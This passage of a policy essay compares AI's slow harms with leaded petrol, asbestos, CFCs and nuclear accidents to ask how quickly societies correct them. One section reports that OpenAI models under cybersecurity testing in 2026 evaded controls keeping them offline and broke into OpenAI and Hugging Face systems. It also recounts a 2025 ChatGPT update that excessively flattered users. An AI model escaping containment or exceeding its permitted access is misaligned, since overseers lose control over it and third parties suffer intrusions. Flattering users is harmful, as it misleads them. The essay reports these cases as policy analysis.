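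That is a good example of precaution that would have done harm, but the comparison is weaker for slow harms. With encryption or cyberattacks, a criminal misuses the company's product to harm the victim. If a companion chatbot makes its users lonelier, the company itself has sold them the cause, as General Motors did with leaded petrol. The argument also doesn't extend to laws on present harms, such as deepfakes and job displacement, according to a review on the legal site Jotwell.

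Narayanan and Kapoor admit that resilience is underfunded and that the United States is bad at ordinary policymaking. Both sides of the debate favour transparency and auditing, yet Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no concrete federal action on either. They would still rather improve ordinary government than bypass it. That may be wise over the long run, but their account gives little reason to expect a quick response to a harm that builds slowly.

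People harmed by AI might force a correction. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), people who experience AI mainly as lost work or lost autonomy may organise against it, though current protests are too small to halt its spread. Opposition is more likely when the cause of the harm is clear, as when an illustrator loses customers to an image generator, than when someone's judgement weakens so slowly that they may not notice.

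### Quick action after sudden incidents

In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests, several of OpenAI's models got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). OpenAI didn't catch the intrusion when it happened (eWeek, *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). By 18 August it had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. On 26 August OpenAI and two independent research organisations each published a technical report (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

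The response came within weeks, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The date of the harm and its victim were known, and computer records could show what the models had done. One company controlled the cause and could stop it without anyone else's permission. Even so, OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

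The five deaths at the Bayway plant in 1924 also quickly led to local bans and a pause in sales. But these were a response to the poisoning of workers, and city children went on breathing lead from exhaust for the next half century. OpenAI's pause likewise applied to training and did not address the effects of chatbots that hundreds of millions of people were already using.

AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of events that changed public policy on technology, suggests that the response to an event depends more on how shocking it is than on how much harm it does. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 did too little harm to measure, yet no company began building another American nuclear plant for decades. Many planned plants had already been cancelled before the accident, however. European opposition to genetically modified food grew after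 an outbreak of a cattle disease unrelated to genetic modification. AI Impacts warns that it did not check every case thoroughly.

A slow harm can still cause a shock if someone reveals it all at once. For decades, researchers in Tuskegee, Alabama, left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated to study how the disease progressed. A journalist reported this in 1972, and Congress passed a law on research ethics two years later. The publication of Antarctic ozone measurements had a similar effect in 1985. In both cases someone had kept records that allowed a single report to show years of damage. Nobody keeps such records for most of the slow harms that people suspect AI of causing.

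### How AI differs from a pollutant

Some differences between AI and the four products would make mistakes with AI easier to correct. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can change it for every user overnight. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and withdrew it within days. General Motors could not have recalled the lead that had already settled in the soil.

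A company that runs its own AI model could give a new feature to a random half of consenting users and follow both groups, which no maker of asbestos could have done. But the same control lets the company spread a mistake to all its users at once. And nobody can recall an open-weight model, which people can download and run themselves.

AI has also spread unevenly. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses it in some countries, but probably less than 10 per cent does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Researchers could compare places that adopt it at different times, though they would have to allow for other differences between those places, and the opportunity may last only a few years. By the 1960s, researchers studying lead could not make such a comparison.

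Bengio and colleagues also say that people have adopted AI faster than they did the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such comparisons ignore how much people use AI and how expensive early computers were. Their point weakens the comparison with computers, but a product can do harm even if people use it only a few hours a week.

AI's generality makes mistakes harder to correct. Leaded petrol had one use, and researchers eventually knew to look for lead in children's blood. One chatbot can tutor a child, draft a contract and keep someone company, so no single agency is responsible for it and no single test would show its effects. Few people would accept a general ban on something with so many uses. Regulators could still restrict one use at a time, as the United States did when it banned CFCs in spray cans but not in refrigerators.

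Some of the damage from the older products also reversed naturally once people stopped adding to it. Rain eventually removes chlorine that drifts down from the stratosphere, and blood lead falls within months of exposure ending. A skill that a profession has stopped teaching would not return on its own. If a hospital's doctors had come to rely on AI, the hospital would have to retrain them, which would be much easier while some staff still remembered how to work without it.
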